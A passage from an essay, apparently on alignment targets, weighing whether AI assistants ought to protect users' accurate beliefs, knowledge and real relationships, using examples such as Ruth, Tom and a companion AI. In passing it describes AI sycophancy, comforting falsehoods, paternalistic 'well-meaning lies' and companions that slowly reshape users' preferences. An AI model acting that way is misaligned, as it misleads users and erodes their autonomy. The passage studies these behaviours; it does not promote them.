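The rule excludes the flattering answer, however much Ruth would enjoy it, and permits the other answer. The assistant doesn't need to know whether her brother knew the date, as long as it is suitably uncertain. Because the rule applies to each belief separately, the assistant can't make up for misleading Ruth about her brother by informing her about something else.

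But the rule requires little of an assistant that finds people already mistaken. Kanwal and Tran allow a system to reduce errors where the evidence is reliable, but require only that it not make them worse. Someone who had always lived in an experience machine could stay there without breaking the rule, provided her false beliefs didn't become more false. An assistant can also comply by saying nothing. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that refusal satisfies all their limits too, and treat it as a last resort.

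Kanwal and Tran combine this rule with several others. One requires that a person looking back wouldn't prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. Another caps how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The cap matters because a companion could gradually teach Tom to want nobody else's company, and he might then look back and approve. They haven't set the size of any of these limits, so a developer couldn't apply them yet.

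### Accurate beliefs and missing knowledge

Suppose Ruth's feed shows her ten accurate stories about a plan to close a local care home, all arguing for closure. A developer who scored each story for accuracy would find nothing wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that people given information chosen to fit their hypotheses became more confident in them but got no closer to the truth.

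The limit on growing error would catch this in principle, because unwarranted confidence raises expected error, but someone would have to think to measure that belief. The limit would also miss a feed that never mentioned the care home, because Ruth would have no belief about the closure that could become less accurate. The Argentine test profiles' feeds might have passed for the same reason.

Now suppose the closure is a good idea, and the ten stories persuade Ruth of it. Her belief is accurate, but she doesn't know that a company hoping to buy the site paid to promote the stories. The same feed would have persuaded her even if the plan had been terrible. Her belief passes both tests, yet she lacks knowledge of her situation. A developer could fix the rule by making it also protect beliefs about who chose the stories and why.

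No such repair would help if Tom stopped seeing his friends because he preferred his companion. He knows exactly what the companion is, so he has no false belief for an accuracy test to detect. A target meant to protect real relationships has to mention them, directly or through a fuller account of what Tom values.

An assistant that promoted real relationships would need a view about how Tom should spend his evenings, so a rule that it must never discourage him from seeing people is easier to defend than an instruction to encourage him to see them more.

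### Whether reflective preferences already include it

On the reflective-preference view, contact with reality doesn't need to be a separate value in the target. If Ruth would want the truth after thinking about it, a target built from her reflective preferences already gives truth the weight she does, and a separate term would count it twice. For people who care less about the truth, the target would give it less weight.

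Counting accuracy twice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose Ruth's satisfaction scores already include 2 points for each unit of accuracy, and the developer wants accuracy to have a total weight of 6. The developer should then add a weight of 4, and the comforting answer scores higher than the honest one, 10.2 to 9.6. If the developer didn't notice the overlap and added 6, the honest answer would score higher, 11.4 to 10.8.

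However, the objection assumes that Ruth can tell which answer is accurate. If the comforting answer convinces her, she will credit it with accuracy it doesn't have, as some users of Claude seem to have done. A separate term therefore corrects ordinary satisfaction ratings more than it duplicates them. Double counting is a problem only if the ratings come from well-informed users.

Such ratings are hard to get. A developer could ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing views can influence their answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper difficulty. To correct for ignorance or bias in people's preferences, somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances disqualify a choice, and the preferences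 themselves can't settle that. In Tom's case, somebody would have to decide how much he must learn about grief, or about language models, before his wish to hear his wife's voice counts as reflective.

Giving people the facts first also means they need accurate beliefs only during the procedure, not necessarily afterward. Tom could learn everything relevant and then ask to forget it.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and separate their values from cravings, fads and social pressure. An ordinary preference model might register only that Ruth scrolled for an hour. A thick model could record that she was trying to keep up with her friends, which an hour of strangers' videos didn't help her do. Contact with reality wouldn't need to be a separate value, because she already wants to be in touch with her actual friends. This approach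 handles relationships much better than an accuracy score does. But Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, and someone would have to decide what a model of friendship includes.

Agreement between a user and her assistant is also weak evidence that either is right. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose assistants learn their values and pull them back towards what they valued before. In the model, how much someone uses an assistant depends on how closely it matches her values, not on how well those values suit a changing world. Her values and the assistant's can therefore both become outdated while she relies on it completely, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". The model is based on assumptions rather than observations, and it concerns values, but shared factual mistakes could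 persist in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people want more from an adviser than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from the value they ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what that value seemed to favour (40%). The preference was modest, since chance would give each adviser 33%, and some participants may have picked the most surprising reply. Still, an assistant trained only to match people's conclusions would have missed this preference.

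### People who would choose the machine

If contact with reality is a separate value, an AI system might work against the informed choice of someone like Carlsmith's friend, who would happily enter an experience machine. That looks like paternalism. Even if developers gave the value a small weight, the system would still be pursuing something for him that he doesn't want.

A limit that people can waive avoids this. The assistant would protect everyone's contact with reality by default, even if they had never thought about it, and anyone who understood what they were giving up could switch the protection off. Marchal and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which some limits apply to everyone, such as a refusal to produce content that incites violence. Beyond those, the assistant would add important context by default but leave the user in control. Someone curious about flat-earth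 theory could explore how its believers reason, and the assistant would include the scientific objections unless she declined them.

It is hard to make sure that a waiver is informed. A companion that has already distorted Tom's beliefs shouldn't be the one to ask for his consent. Consent to one thing also doesn't extend to everything else. Tom might agree to hear his wife's voice without agreeing to false reassurance about his chest pains. When Park and colleagues asked people about using the advisers for new tasks, people rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, but in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

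A waiver should also be reversible, but people can't take back a waiver they have forgotten giving. Nozick's machine released its users every two years, so they could at least reconsider. Tom also can't waive anything on behalf of his sister, who may think he wrote the letters his companion drafts for him.

Protecting the truth isn't always paternalistic. Kazeev and Phan worry about well-meaning lies, which a system tells when it puts its own judgment of what is good for people above their right to know. Banning such lies leaves Ruth free to make her own mistakes.

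### Relying on honesty rules

Honesty rules avoid most of these disputes because they govern the assistant's conduct and leave users to run their own lives. They are also easier to check. Kazeev and Phan propose asking a model the same thing in different ways and comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. *The Polite Liar* (2025) recommends that a model express only as much confidence as its evidence warrants, and considers it a failure when a user is satisfied but trusts a fabrication. Strict rules of this kind could prevent much flattery, especially if they also cover answers that omit information to win approval.

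But a ranked feed makes no statements of its own, so rules about what an assistant says would leave it untouched.

An assistant that never says anything false can also leave a mistake uncorrected if nobody asks about it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants correct such mistakes by having simulated users send a dense paragraph that contains one piece of misinformation and makes no request. Rules against lying don't specify how often an assistant should interrupt people with corrections.

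### Who decides what is real

Any target that includes accuracy gives somebody the power to decide what is accurate. When hundreds of millions of people use the same assistant, a developer's mistake about a disputed question could spread to all of them. Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting their rule to factual errors, excluding moral disagreement, and advising caution where the evidence is poor. That helps with clear cases, but people often mix facts and values. Ruth's belief that her brother "abandoned" their mother is partly a claim about how often he visited and partly a judgment of him.

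Marchal and colleagues want assistants to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why people disagree, for example because data are missing or experts interpret the existing data differently. On a disputed question, accuracy would then mean describing the dispute correctly without taking a side. They also recommend that the systems that supply people's knowledge be transparent, open to revision and not all controlled by one owner.

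Governments may also want to decide what a model tells people. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that make a model leave something out, such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", from laws that make it assert something false. They think a developer can comply honestly with a law requiring omission by telling users, where the law allows, that the law has affected an answer. If a law requires a model to assert something false, the developer must either break its own honesty rule or leave the market.

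Knowledge of one's situation raises fewer of these problems. A platform can tell Ruth who paid to promote the care-home stories without taking a position on whether the home should close. People who distrust every official account may still agree that they should know who selected what they read.

### Measuring it

A rule about beliefs is hard to enforce because no one can observe beliefs directly. A system has to ask people what they believe or infer it from what they say and do. Asking can change people's minds, so a system that asks Ruth whether her brother knew the date might make her doubt that he did. *HumanAgencyBench* avoids the problem by measuring what the assistant does, but it can't show whether a correction would change anyone's beliefs.

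Researchers can score forecasts and factual questions once the answers are known. They have no comparable score for how real a friendship is, and counting Tom's phone calls to his sister would be a crude substitute. Slow effects are even harder to measure. Marchal and colleagues warn that a loss of thinking skills might take years to appear. These difficulties are a reason to start with modest limits that auditors can test rather than ambitious aims that nobody can measure. But the unmeasured parts may matter just as much, and a developer that optimises only what it can measure may neglect them.

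### Evidence that would favour each view

A year-long trial could test several of these views at once. Researchers would randomly assign each volunteer one of three assistants. One would follow honesty rules only, another would also avoid increasing users' errors unless they waived that protection, and the last would actively promote accurate beliefs and human contact. At the start and end, they would record what volunteers believed about matters they had discussed, whether volunteers knew what had shaped the assistant's answers, and how much time they spent with other people.

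If people with the honesty-only assistant did as well as everyone else, honesty rules would probably be enough for assistants, though feeds would need a separate trial. The case for the waivable limit would be stronger if the second group ended up better informed, and if those who waived the protection still endorsed their choice after a month without the comforting falsehoods. Widespread regret would suggest that people were not well informed when they waived it.

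To test the reflective-preference view, researchers would need to predict which answers people will endorse after learning the facts, including answers they dislike at first. If the predictions were still accurate months later, and didn't depend much on how the researchers presented the facts, developers would have less need for a separate term for contact with reality. The case for a separate term would be stronger if researchers kept predicting that people would endorse comforting answers that they later rejected, and stronger still if informed people kept giving up comfort for truths they couldn't use.
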